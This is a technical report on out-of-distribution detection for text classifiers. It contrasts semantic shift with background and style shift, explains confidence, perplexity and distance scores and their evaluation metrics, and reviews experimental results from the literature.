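# Semantic shift versus background and style shift in detecting unfamiliar text

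## How a system decides that a text is unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. Text that resembles the training data is called in-distribution (ID), and text from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector gives each text a familiarity score, and the system answers if the score is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. When it abstains, it might tell the user that it has no answer or pass the text to a person.

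Suppose a classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative receives a book review, a film review whose writer asks for a refund, and a recipe. The book review contains much the same words of praise or complaint as a film review, but it is about chapters and prose instead of scenes and actors. Researchers call this a background shift, because the background is new but the labels still fit. The refund request has a familiar background, with mentions of the cinema, the cast and the dull second half, but it also contains a demand that neither label covers. Researchers call this a semantic shift. The recipe is new in both background and meaning.

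A system might abstain on each of these texts for a different reason. It may well label the book review correctly, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, warn that accuracy tends to fall on such text, and they consider rejection a practical precaution where wrong predictions have serious consequences. The refund request has no right label, since "negative" describes the writer's mood but not what the writer wants. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, give a similar example, a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. The recipe has no sentiment to classify, so any label would be meaningless. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, use nearly the same example, a news summariser that receives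 a recipe. They also report that earlier researchers saw a summariser trained on BBC articles commonly produce the sentence "All images are copyrighted" for articles from CNN.

Whether a text is unfamiliar depends on the task's data. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) text as text that differs from the deployed detector's reference data, whether or not similar text appeared in the language model's original training corpus. A recipe is therefore OOD for the film-review classifier, even though that corpus very probably contained recipes.

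### From text to numbers

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Pooling then merges the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, called its embedding. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) reports that the plain average is the most common default and lists current embedding models whose vectors have between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers. One of the models in *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) uses a smaller vector, representing the abstract of a medical article by 768 numbers, which then serve as fixed input to a classifier.

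Texts that share many properties tend to have embeddings that lie close together, and distance-based detection relies on this. The properties that matter depend on the model's training. Averaging a text's token vectors also loses information. Hofmann and colleagues construct a toy case in which every familiar text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages fall near (0, 0), so a distance computed from the average cannot separate the two groups.

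Training usually happens in two steps, which *BERT* (2018) described for an influential early language model. In pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text, for instance by filling in masked words. In fine-tuning, the developers adjust all the pretrained parameters using labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The same text therefore has a pretrained embedding and a fine-tuned one, and the two can differ a great deal. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) measured the change in RoBERTa, a model of the BERT family, using film reviews from the IMDB dataset. Before fine-tuning, the average embeddings of the positive and negative reviews pointed in almost the same direction, 0.6 degrees apart. After one pass of fine-tuning, they were 87 degrees apart, and classification accuracy had risen from 50%, the level expected from guessing,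 to about 94%.

### Four scores

Chen and colleagues sort detectors into confidence, density and distance methods, according to where the score comes from. The four scores below date from 2022 or earlier and are still in use. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, used perplexity, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance as the baselines for their 2026 method. In each formula, *x* is the text, and a higher score means a more familiar text.

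The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. A classifier computes a raw number $z_k$ for each label $k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\,p(y=k\mid x).$$

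MSP measures how clearly one known label beats the others. If the film classifier gives its two labels probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the score is 0.97. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55, close to the two-label minimum of 0.5. A text can score high without resembling a film review. The refund request could do so because its complaints support a confident "negative". The exponential also inflates small differences between the raw numbers. Raw numbers of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.88, and 4 and 0 give 0.98. In an image experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

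Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the probability a classifier gives its chosen label is a poor guide by itself, but that ranking texts by this probability helps identify unfamiliar ones. A small classifier trained on IMDB movie reviews was less confident on the product review than on the IMDB review in about 95% of random pairs. Five years later, Arora and colleagues ran a similar test with a far stronger classifier, RoBERTa fine-tuned on IMDB, using Yelp reviews of businesses as the unfamiliar text. The same score ranked only 67% of pairs correctly.

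Perplexity is the usual density score. It comes from a language model that predicts each token $x_t$ from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),\qquad S_{\mathrm{PPL}}(x)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}.$$

This measures how predictable the wording is, token by token, to a model fitted to ID text; labels play no part. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every token 0.5, the perplexity is 2. (The formula that Arora and colleagues print has no minus sign, which makes it the reciprocal, the same quantity as $S_{\mathrm{PPL}}$.)

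Without the division by $T$, the score depends heavily on text length. Reviews in SST-2, a set of one- or two-sentence film reviews, average 19 tokens, and those in IMDB average 230. At a probability of 0.1 per token, the summed log-probability is about −44 for the short review and −530 for the long one, although both are equally predictable per token. Arora and colleagues tried the undivided sum with IMDB as the ID data and SST-2 as the OOD data. The short OOD reviews almost always scored as more probable than the long ID reviews, which is the reverse of the correct ranking.

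Distance scores work on embeddings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score for image classifiers, and Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied it to requests addressed to dialogue systems:

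$$S_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

$z$ is the embedding of the text, $\mu_c$ is the mean embedding of the ID training texts with label $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how widely the ID embeddings spread around their class means in each direction. The score measures whether a text lies within the usual spread of at least one known class. Suppose the embeddings have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, with no correlation between them. A text two units from the class mean has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1 if it lies along the first direction and 4/0.25 = 16 if it lies along the second. When there are no labels, Podolskiy and colleagues measure the distance to the mean of all the ID texts.

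The Mahalanobis score presumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that image embeddings failed a statistical test of this assumption, and they dropped it. Their method scales every embedding to length 1, computes its distance to each ID training embedding, and takes the *k*-th smallest:

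$$S_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x)=-\lVert \hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\rVert_2,\qquad \hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}.$$

A text counts as familiar if at least *k* known texts lie nearby, regardless of where the class means are. Setting *k* above 1 prevents a single stray training text from making everything around it look familiar. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and *k* = 200 for a set with a hundred classes.

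### Thresholds and error rates

A detector needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and the threshold is usually set from ID data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to do this for nearest-neighbour distance. The distance from each of the *n* reference items to its *k*-th neighbour is computed, the distances are sorted in ascending order, and the one at position *n*(1 − α) becomes the threshold, where α is the chosen tolerable error rate. With 1,000 items and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th distance, and any later input with a greater distance counts as OOD. By design, the detector then rejects about 5% of ID inputs.

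To grade a detector, an evaluator might mix 20 film reviews with 20 out-of-distribution texts and rank all 40 by the detector's scores.

| Position, least familiar first | Texts |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | 12 OOD texts |
| 13 | 1 film review |
| 14–20 | 7 OOD texts |
| 21–29 | 9 film reviews |
| 30 | 1 OOD text |
| 31–40 | 10 film reviews |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID text ranks as more familiar than a random OOD text, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on a threshold. The example has 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The twelve lowest-ranked OOD texts each rank below all 20 reviews (240 correct pairs), the next seven each rank below 19 reviews (133), and the last ranks below ten (10). That makes 383 correct pairs, an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

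Unlike AUROC, FPR95 uses a fixed threshold. It is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts, so lower is better. In the example, accepting 19 of the 20 reviews puts the threshold just above position 13. Eight of the 20 OOD texts lie above it, so FPR95 is 40%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 can therefore miss two in five OOD texts at this threshold.

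The same detector can perform very differently on different kinds of unfamiliar text. Hofmann and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to the inputs of a summariser trained on BBC articles. The score had an AUROC of 0.998 and an FPR95 of 0.2% for chat dialogues, but 0.69 and 92% for news from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their own method, which uses a learned weighting of the token vectors instead of a plain average, improved the CNN and Daily Mail figures to 0.97 and 13%.

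An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the OOD texts as more familiar. Saghir found this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small 2025-era model, on hateful and ordinary tweets of matched length. A distance score fitted to the ordinary tweets got 0.444, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples got 0.644 from the same features, so the features did carry some information about the difference. The centre of the hateful tweets lay farther from the reference, but these tweets clustered more tightly than the ordinary ones, and many of them individually lay closer to the reference.

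Neither measure reflects how rare OOD texts are in practice. If 100 texts in 10,000 are OOD, the threshold in the example flags 60 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 ID texts, so only about one in nine flagged texts is OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

Papers also define the 95% error rate in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues (who call it FAR95) and Uppaal and colleagues (FPR95) set the detector to accept 95% of ID texts and measure the share of OOD texts that it also accepts. This is the more common definition, and this report uses "FPR95" in this sense unless otherwise noted. Arora and colleagues, who also write FAR95, set the detector to flag 95% of OOD texts and measure the share of ID texts that it wrongly flags. In the example above, a detector that flags 19 of the 20 OOD texts also wrongly flags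 one film review, so the error rate is 5% under this definition, compared with 40% under the other.

Published error rates differ just as much. Both teams fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, on SST-2 and used perplexity to detect IMDB reviews. Arora and colleagues report an error rate of 8.6%, and Chen and colleagues report 64.7%. The two figures measure different errors, so they do not show which detector was better, though details of training may also account for part of the gap.

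Podolskiy and colleagues reported both versions of the error rate for the same detectors on CLINC150, a set of requests to a dialogue system. A long short-term memory network, an older type of classifier, had an error rate with MSP of 31.2% when OOD detection was held at 95% and 50.7% when ID acceptance was held at 95%. The choice of definition can change which method looks better. With a convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance had a lower error rate than MSP when OOD detection was fixed (16.4% versus 26.4%), but a higher one when ID acceptance was fixed (27.8% versus 24.4%). AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same if the two groups swap roles and the sign of the score is reversed.

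## Background shift and semantic shift: the definition and its first test

A film-review classifier can still label a book review, but it has no label for a refund request. Arora and colleagues turned this difference into a definition in 2021. They describe a text *x* by a list of features and assume that the list divides into two parts:

$$\phi(x)=[\phi_s(x);\ \phi_b(x)].$$

The semantic features $\phi_s$ vary with the label *y*, and the background features $\phi_b$ do not:

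$$p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\neq p(\phi_s(x)),\qquad p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)=p(\phi_b(x)).$$

They also assume that the two parts are independent, so $p(x)=p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$. Each *p* stands for the true distribution of the data, which a trained model can only approximate.

In film reviews, "beautifully" is a semantic feature because positive reviews contain it more often. "Movie" is a background feature if positive and negative reviews contain it equally often. Book reviews differ from film reviews mainly in background features such as "movie". A semantic shift typically comes with a new class, as when a question-answering system receives a question that has no answer. Arora and colleagues concede that both kinds of feature often change at once, and they name each shift after the kind that changes more.

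Arora and colleagues exclude what they call task shift, where the text belongs to a different kind of task, as with the recipe sent to a film-review classifier. They exclude it because users usually know what a system is for. In doing so, they criticize earlier evaluations, many of which used one task's dataset as familiar text and another's as unfamiliar text.

The split has two precursors, neither about text classification. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) worked mainly on bacterial DNA. They divided an input into a background component, which follows the general statistics of the population, and a semantic component, which carries patterns specific to the training data. For text, they suggested that very frequent words such as "the" form the background. They assumed "for simplicity" that the two components are independent, so that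 a ratio of two likelihoods would cancel the background. Their split does not use labels, whereas Arora and colleagues define both parts by their relation to the label.

For its image experiments, *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) defines a semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training, and a non-semantic shift as the appearance of known classes in another form, such as a sketch. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object. Its confidence score, MSP, had an AUROC of 0.751 for photographs of new objects, 0.755 for sketches of known objects and 0.818 for sketches of new objects. The score they proposed had AUROCs of 0.698, 0.845 and 0.891, respectively. New objects in a familiar style were the hardest to detect with both scores.

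### Why confidence and density respond to different parts

The definition implies that a classifier's confidence depends on the semantic features alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given a text is proportional to the probability of the text given the label, times the label's overall frequency:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(y\mid x)&\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)\\
&=p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)\\
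&=p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)\\
&\propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line splits the text into its two parts. The third uses the definition of a background feature, which has the same distribution under every label. The factor $p(\phi_b)$ then multiplies the score of every label equally, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A density score keeps both parts:

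$$\log p(x)=\log p(\phi_s)+\log p(\phi_b).$$

Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that "best" occurs in 8% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. Suppose also that half of the reviews with each label contain "movie" and one in a thousand contains "book". A review with "best" and "movie" is positive with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8, and so is a review with "best" and "book", but the second combination is 500 times less probable. Replacing "movie" with "book" would therefore change a density score sharply but leave MSP unchanged.

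The definition requires the two parts to be independent overall, but the second line of the derivation also needs them to be independent within each label. Suppose that one review in five is sarcastic, whatever the verdict, and that sarcastic reviewers write "great" when they mean "awful" and the reverse. If half of the verdicts are positive, sarcasm is independent of both the label and the word, and the word still matches the label four times in five. This example meets every condition of the definition, with sarcasm as a background feature. Yet the right label for "great" depends on whether the review is sarcastic, so a good classifier has to use that feature.

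The derivation also describes an ideal classifier, and a trained one may behave differently. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result about training for a simple case, in which the classifier is linear and the classes are round Gaussian clouds. The semantic difference space is made up of all the directions along which the class centres differ. Under mild assumptions about training, the classifier's weights shrink to zero in every other direction, so changes in those directions don't affect its output.

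They checked this with four-dimensional artificial data in which two dimensions distinguished the classes. When the unfamiliar class had the same position as a known class in those two dimensions, MSP's AUROC was between 0.505 and 0.516, wherever the class lay in the other two. When it moved in the first two dimensions, the AUROC was between 0.784 and 0.795. Long and colleagues extend the theorem to non-linear models, but only under conditions such as independent inputs, and they regard the extension as conceptual.

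### The simulation

Arora and colleagues first tried the argument on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. A coin flip chooses one of two classes, and each example consists of 200 numbers. In the basic setting, 40 of these are semantic, with an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The remaining 160 are background and average 0 in both classes. All of them have a variance of 1. The best possible classifier then computes

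$$\log\frac{p(y=1\mid x)}{p(y=0\mid x)}=2\sum_{j=1}^{40}x_j,$$

in which no background number appears.

The test simulated a background shift by adding a constant α to every background number. With α = 0.5 and 160 background numbers, the average squared distance from the class centre rises from 200 to 240. This changes the density but not the log-odds, so the density score improved as the shift grew and the confidence score did not.

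For semantic shifts, they varied the overlap *r*, the share of semantic features common to the familiar and unfamiliar examples. A larger *r* means a weaker shift, since all the semantic features coincide at *r* = 1, although they write the opposite. Both scores were at chance with full overlap and nearly perfect with none. In between, confidence generally did better.

These results confirm the algebra on data built to satisfy the definition. The next experiments test whether real text satisfies it.

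### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Arora and colleagues measured confidence as the MSP of RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned as a classifier. They measured density as the inverse of a text's perplexity under GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on the ID texts. Both models date from 2019 and have a little over 100 million parameters.

Only two of the 14 pairs test semantic shift. One uses articles from the news site HuffPost, with the five most frequent categories as ID and the other 36 as OOD. The second uses DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia texts in 14 classes, with four classes as ID and ten as OOD. The remaining 12 pairs test background shift. Six use sets of reviews labeled positive or negative, and six use sets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis).

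| ID | OOD | Shift | Perplexity, AUROC | MSP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Top-5 | News Rest | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia Top-4 | DBPedia Rest | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | background | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| IMDB | Yelp | background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | background | 0.989 | 0.859 |
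| Yelp | IMDB | background | 0.866 | 0.618 |
| SNLI | RTE | background | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| SNLI | MNLI | background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| RTE | SNLI | background | 0.812 | 0.451 |
| RTE | MNLI | background | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| MNLI | SNLI | background | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| MNLI | RTE | background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

MSP won both semantic pairs, and perplexity won 11 of the 12 background pairs. The exception had MNLI as the ID set and RTE as the OOD set. The semantic part also changes somewhat in this pair, because RTE has two labels and MNLI has three, but the same is true of SNLI against RTE, where perplexity won easily. Perplexity also won when MNLI and RTE were swapped, so the type of shift cannot be all that matters. The breadth of the ID data may matter too, since MNLI covers ten genres and a language model fitted to such a mixture probably gives few other sentences a low probability.

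An appendix to the paper by Arora and colleagues makes the evidence about background shift stronger than these 12 pairs alone. It compares five genres within MNLI, such as fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. The task and labels stay the same, and only the genre differs. Perplexity beat MSP on all 20 pairs, with AUROCs from 0.606 to 0.927, compared with 0.453 to 0.592 for MSP.

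The semantic half of the claim rests on much less evidence. There are only two ID/OOD pairs, and only the news pair favours MSP on both measures. On DBPedia, MSP does better on one measure, but perplexity wrongly flags fewer ID texts when the detector must catch 95% of the OOD texts.

Two further experiments varied the size of the shift in real text. To vary the background, Arora and colleagues added 25 to 200 words to short film reviews, using Wikipedia text for the ID reviews and online comments for the OOD ones. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the added text grew longer, and it was more sensitive to the change than MSP. To vary the meaning, they started with the 40 most frequent news categories as ID and moved ten at a time to the OOD side. MSP was more sensitive to this change, and its AUROC rose with each step. The second result is harder to interpret because each step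 also left the classifier with fewer categories to tell apart, which may have raised its confidence on ID texts regardless of any shift.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) found a different pattern with a later score, which measures how smoothly a network transforms a text from one layer to the next. On a background shift from SST reviews to Yelp reviews, this score clearly beat every other method tested, some of which did worse than chance. On a semantic shift it performed poorly. The paper suggests that the other methods failed on Yelp because the classifiers label Yelp reviews better than the SST reviews they trained on. A score based on confidence would then rank the unfamiliar reviews as more familiar.

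When Arora and colleagues switched to models about three times as large, MSP became much better at separating IMDB from Yelp, but its performance on the news pair hardly changed. They suspect that the larger classifier keeps some background features in its representation, which the derivation for an ideal classifier does not allow for.

### The challenge sets

The framework did worse on challenge sets, which researchers design to expose a model's weaknesses. Arora and colleagues assigned each of eight sets to one type of shift. The ID data are IMDB reviews in the first row of the table and MNLI sentence pairs in the others.

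| Challenge set | How it differs from the ID data | Assigned shift | Perplexity, AUROC | MSP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-IMDB | small edits that reverse the verdict | semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Antonym | hypothesis contradicts the premise through an antonym | semantic | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| Numerical reasoning | the answer depends on quantities | semantic | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| HANS | sentences built from templates | background | 0.983 | 0.550 |
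| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | background | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | background | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | background | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Spelling errors | one misspelled word in the premise | background | 0.439 | 0.577 |

MSP performed better on all three semantic sets, as the framework predicts. It also performed better on four of the five background sets, which contradicts the framework.

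Repetition accounts for the worst perplexity results. A language model predicts a phrase more easily once it has appeared in the text. In an antonym pair, the hypothesis repeats nearly the whole premise, so GPT-2 gave these texts higher probabilities than ordinary MNLI pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.045, meaning that perplexity ranked the two groups almost exactly backwards. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past a perplexity detector.

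HANS complicates this explanation because its premises and hypotheses also share most of their words, yet perplexity detected nearly all of its examples. The unfamiliar sentence templates must have raised perplexity more than the repetition lowered it.

MSP failed on HANS for another reason. In the training data, a premise often implies a hypothesis that overlaps heavily with it, so classifiers learn to rely on overlap. HANS examples keep the overlap, so the classifier stays confident even though overlap no longer predicts implication. Arora and colleagues call such overlap a spurious semantic feature. This shows an ambiguity in their definition, which counts any feature that varies with the label as semantic. If the negative reviews in a training set happened to be shorter, length would be a semantic feature of that set, though few people would call it part of a review's meaning.

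The edited IMDB reviews show another ambiguity. Annotators changed a few words so that a positive review became negative, or the reverse. Arora and colleagues treat this as a semantic shift because the edits alter the features that go with the label. But both labels were in the training data, so a good classifier should give the edited review its new label. In the news and DBPedia pairs, by contrast, a semantic shift means that a text has no correct label. An AUROC near 0.5 is a failure if the texts belong to an unknown class, but it may be what a user wants for edited reviews that the classifier can label correctly.

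### The role of the task

Because the definition refers to labels, the same difference between texts can be a background shift for one task and a semantic shift for another. A change from film reviews to restaurant reviews is a background shift for a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but a semantic shift for one that sorts texts by topic and had no restaurant texts in its training data.

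Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, had made the same point about images. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still identify the bed despite the odd surroundings. They conclude that OOD detection is too broad to be meaningful until someone specifies a context, such as which of these tasks the system performs.

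Text research lacks a direct test of how much the choice of labels matters, but Long and colleagues ran one with images. Using pictures of 300 kinds of object in five visual styles, they trained some classifiers to name the object and others to name the style. MSP detected new kinds of object with an AUROC of 0.751 when the classifier named objects, but only 0.514, close to guessing, when it named styles. The other 14 detection methods they tried also fell to around 0.5. When the test was to detect a new style, rough line drawings, the classifier that named styles did better, with 0.948 against 0.804 for the one that named objects.

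Detection also depends on how fine the training labels are. When Long and colleagues gave pictures of 100 dog breeds the single label "dog", alongside 99 non-dog classes, MSP detected unseen breeds with an AUROC of only 0.514, compared with 0.740 when each breed had its own label. If the same holds for text, MSP would barely detect the first rugby article given to a news classifier with one label for sport, and would be more likely to detect it if the classifier had separate labels for football, tennis and cycling.

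### Shifts that mix both parts

The experiment with visual styles also shows that the two parts are hard to separate. A classifier that names objects should be insensitive to style, and it nearly was when the new style was clip art (AUROC 0.530), but not when it was line drawings (0.804). Long and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each new style. The one tested on clip art named 62% of the objects correctly, and the one tested on line drawings only 15%. They infer that the drawings changed features a classifier needs to recognise objects. A large enough change of style can therefore be a semantic change for the model, even if a person would give the picture the same label.

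Something similar can happen in text when a word's sentiment depends on the subject. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot but a complaint about a car's brakes. Moving from film reviews to car reviews keeps the same two labels but changes the evidence for them, so the semantic features are not independent of the background.

The definition does not need the assumption of independence, because the identity $p(x)=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b\mid\phi_s)$ holds for any data. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines the shifts in this way for images, taking the coarse structure of a picture as the semantic part $\phi_s$ and its fine detail as $\phi_b$. A semantic shift changes the distribution of the coarse structure, while the detail that goes with each structure stays the same. A covariate shift does the opposite. This definition fixes in advance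 which features carry the meaning, regardless of the labels, and it does not show how to divide a sentence in the same way.

Other image research treats the two shifts as matters of degree. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts test images by the strength of each shift and reports that detectors work best when the semantic shift is large and the covariate shift is small. This is hard to reconcile with Hsu and colleagues' result that new objects in a new style were the easiest to detect. The studies used different data and methods, so the disagreement mostly shows that we can't yet rely on a simple rule for how the two shifts combine.

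Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, study the mixed case with images and Amazon product reviews. A new class appears while the known classes also change, and the system can learn from unlabelled examples of the new data. They prove that additional assumptions are necessary, because for any algorithm there are cases where a perfect rule exists but the algorithm does no better than chance. The problem becomes solvable if some available rule fully separates the new class from the known ones and the changed examples of known classes stay within the range of the training data. In their experiments, background shift substantially harmed existing methods for finding new classes.

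Even a detector that reacts to both shifts may not show which one has occurred. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) compared detectors' score distributions for several kinds of unfamiliar image. The detectors separated each kind from the familiar images, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily. They also proved that if a single-number score gives the same value to different inputs, different kinds of data can produce identical score distributions. An operator therefore cannot decide from a low score alone whether to trust the label or add a new class.

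### One distinction under many names

Later text research soon adopted the distinction. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) sorts its datasets into the same two types. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023), Lang, Zheng and colleagues distinguish semantic from non-semantic shift. They call a shift semantic if the set of labels changes, and they count changes of domain, sub-population and style as non-semantic. This test is simpler than dividing features into types, and it avoids the ambiguity over the edited film reviews, which are not a semantic shift under it.

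Image researchers usually call a change that leaves the labels in place "covariate shift". *COOkeD* (2025) and *ClusterMine* (2025) both contrast it with semantic shift, which they define by new classes. *COOkeD* also uses the two shifts to distinguish near-OOD datasets, which have only a semantic shift, from far-OOD datasets, which also have a large covariate shift. On this usage, a book review sent to a film-review classifier is neither near-OOD nor far-OOD, because its labels are familiar.

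The same words have different meanings in other recent works, as the film-review classifier illustrates. If the share of negative reviews doubled after a run of bad films, words such as "boring" would become more common. Under Arora and colleagues' equations, this is a change in semantic features, although no new class has appeared. Chaudhari and colleagues would call it a background shift, their term for any change in the distribution of the known classes, including their proportions.

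*Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) describes classifiers that assign every text outside the known classes to a class named "background". The refund request would belong in that class, though for Arora and colleagues it is the standard example of a semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) links semantic shift to a change in the relationship between the input and its label. That would cover a company that starts counting lukewarm reviews as negative, even though the reviews themselves stay the same.

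*Text Meets Topology* (2025), a study of texts linked in networks, uses a single category that spans both kinds of shift. It creates unfamiliar texts by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms and calls both attribute-level shifts. For a sentiment classifier, synonyms would mostly preserve the label, but antonyms could reverse it.

All the definitions that refer to new classes assume a fixed list of old ones. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that this assumption fails for vision-language models, which can describe almost anything in a picture and whose training data are often secret. Nobody can say with confidence which categories are new to such a model, so Lin and colleagues look for objects whose meaning the training probably covered poorly, either because the object is marginal to the scene or because it has an unusual form. A general-purpose chat assistant raises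 the same difficulty for text, since book reviews, refund requests and recipes are all ordinary inputs to it.

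## Why distance and density scores follow style more than meaning

A distance or density score combines all the ways a text differs from the training data into one number. A change of domain, register or length usually alters many features at once, so it tends to move the score more than a new meaning, which may alter only a few. Researchers who disagree about the remedy mostly accept this explanation, which rests on some arithmetic and on evidence about what information embeddings contain.

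### What embeddings record

Pretrained language models separate domains without being trained on domain labels. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged the token vectors of each sentence and clustered the 10,000 resulting embeddings without using the source labels. They then labelled each cluster with its most common source and calculated the percentage of sentences whose source matched their cluster's label. This was about 88% for BERT with five clusters and 90% for the large version of RoBERTa with 15. A classic topic model, fitted only to these sentences, reached 24% with five clusters.

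Aharoni and Goldberg obtained these figures after compressing the embeddings to their directions of greatest variation. Without this step, BERT still reached 86% with five clusters, but GPT-2 fell from 70% to 38%.

The misplaced sentences suggest that a domain in this experiment is a mixture of topic and style. A line of EU law about "viruses and virus-like organisms" ended up in the medical cluster, evidently because of its topic. Other errors had more to do with form. More than half of the sentences wrongly grouped with the software manuals contained numbers. Of those wrongly grouped with the subtitles, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences.

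Newer embedding models show a similar pattern, although their developers train them to place texts with similar meanings close together. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on mixed collections, such as newspaper articles and summaries of congressional bills that covered the same 21 policy topics. A text's source affected the distances so much that clusters matched the topics poorly. Fan and colleagues then applied linear erasure, a projection that removes all linear correlation with the source label while changing the embeddings as little as possible. On the bills and articles, cluster purity (the share of texts that belong to their cluster's main topic) rose for all ten models, in one case from 0.38 to 0.55. In a multilingual search for documents about the same event, the first result was correct 18% of the time before erasure and 83% after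 it.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the training procedure causes the separation. Developers often draw each training batch from a single source, so the model learns to distinguish texts within a source but rarely compares texts across sources. Texts from different sources can then end up in different regions of the embedding space.

Erasure requires a source label for every text, and a detector has no such labels for an unfamiliar domain. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) studies methods that don't need them and concludes that no single metric can establish whether such a method has worked.

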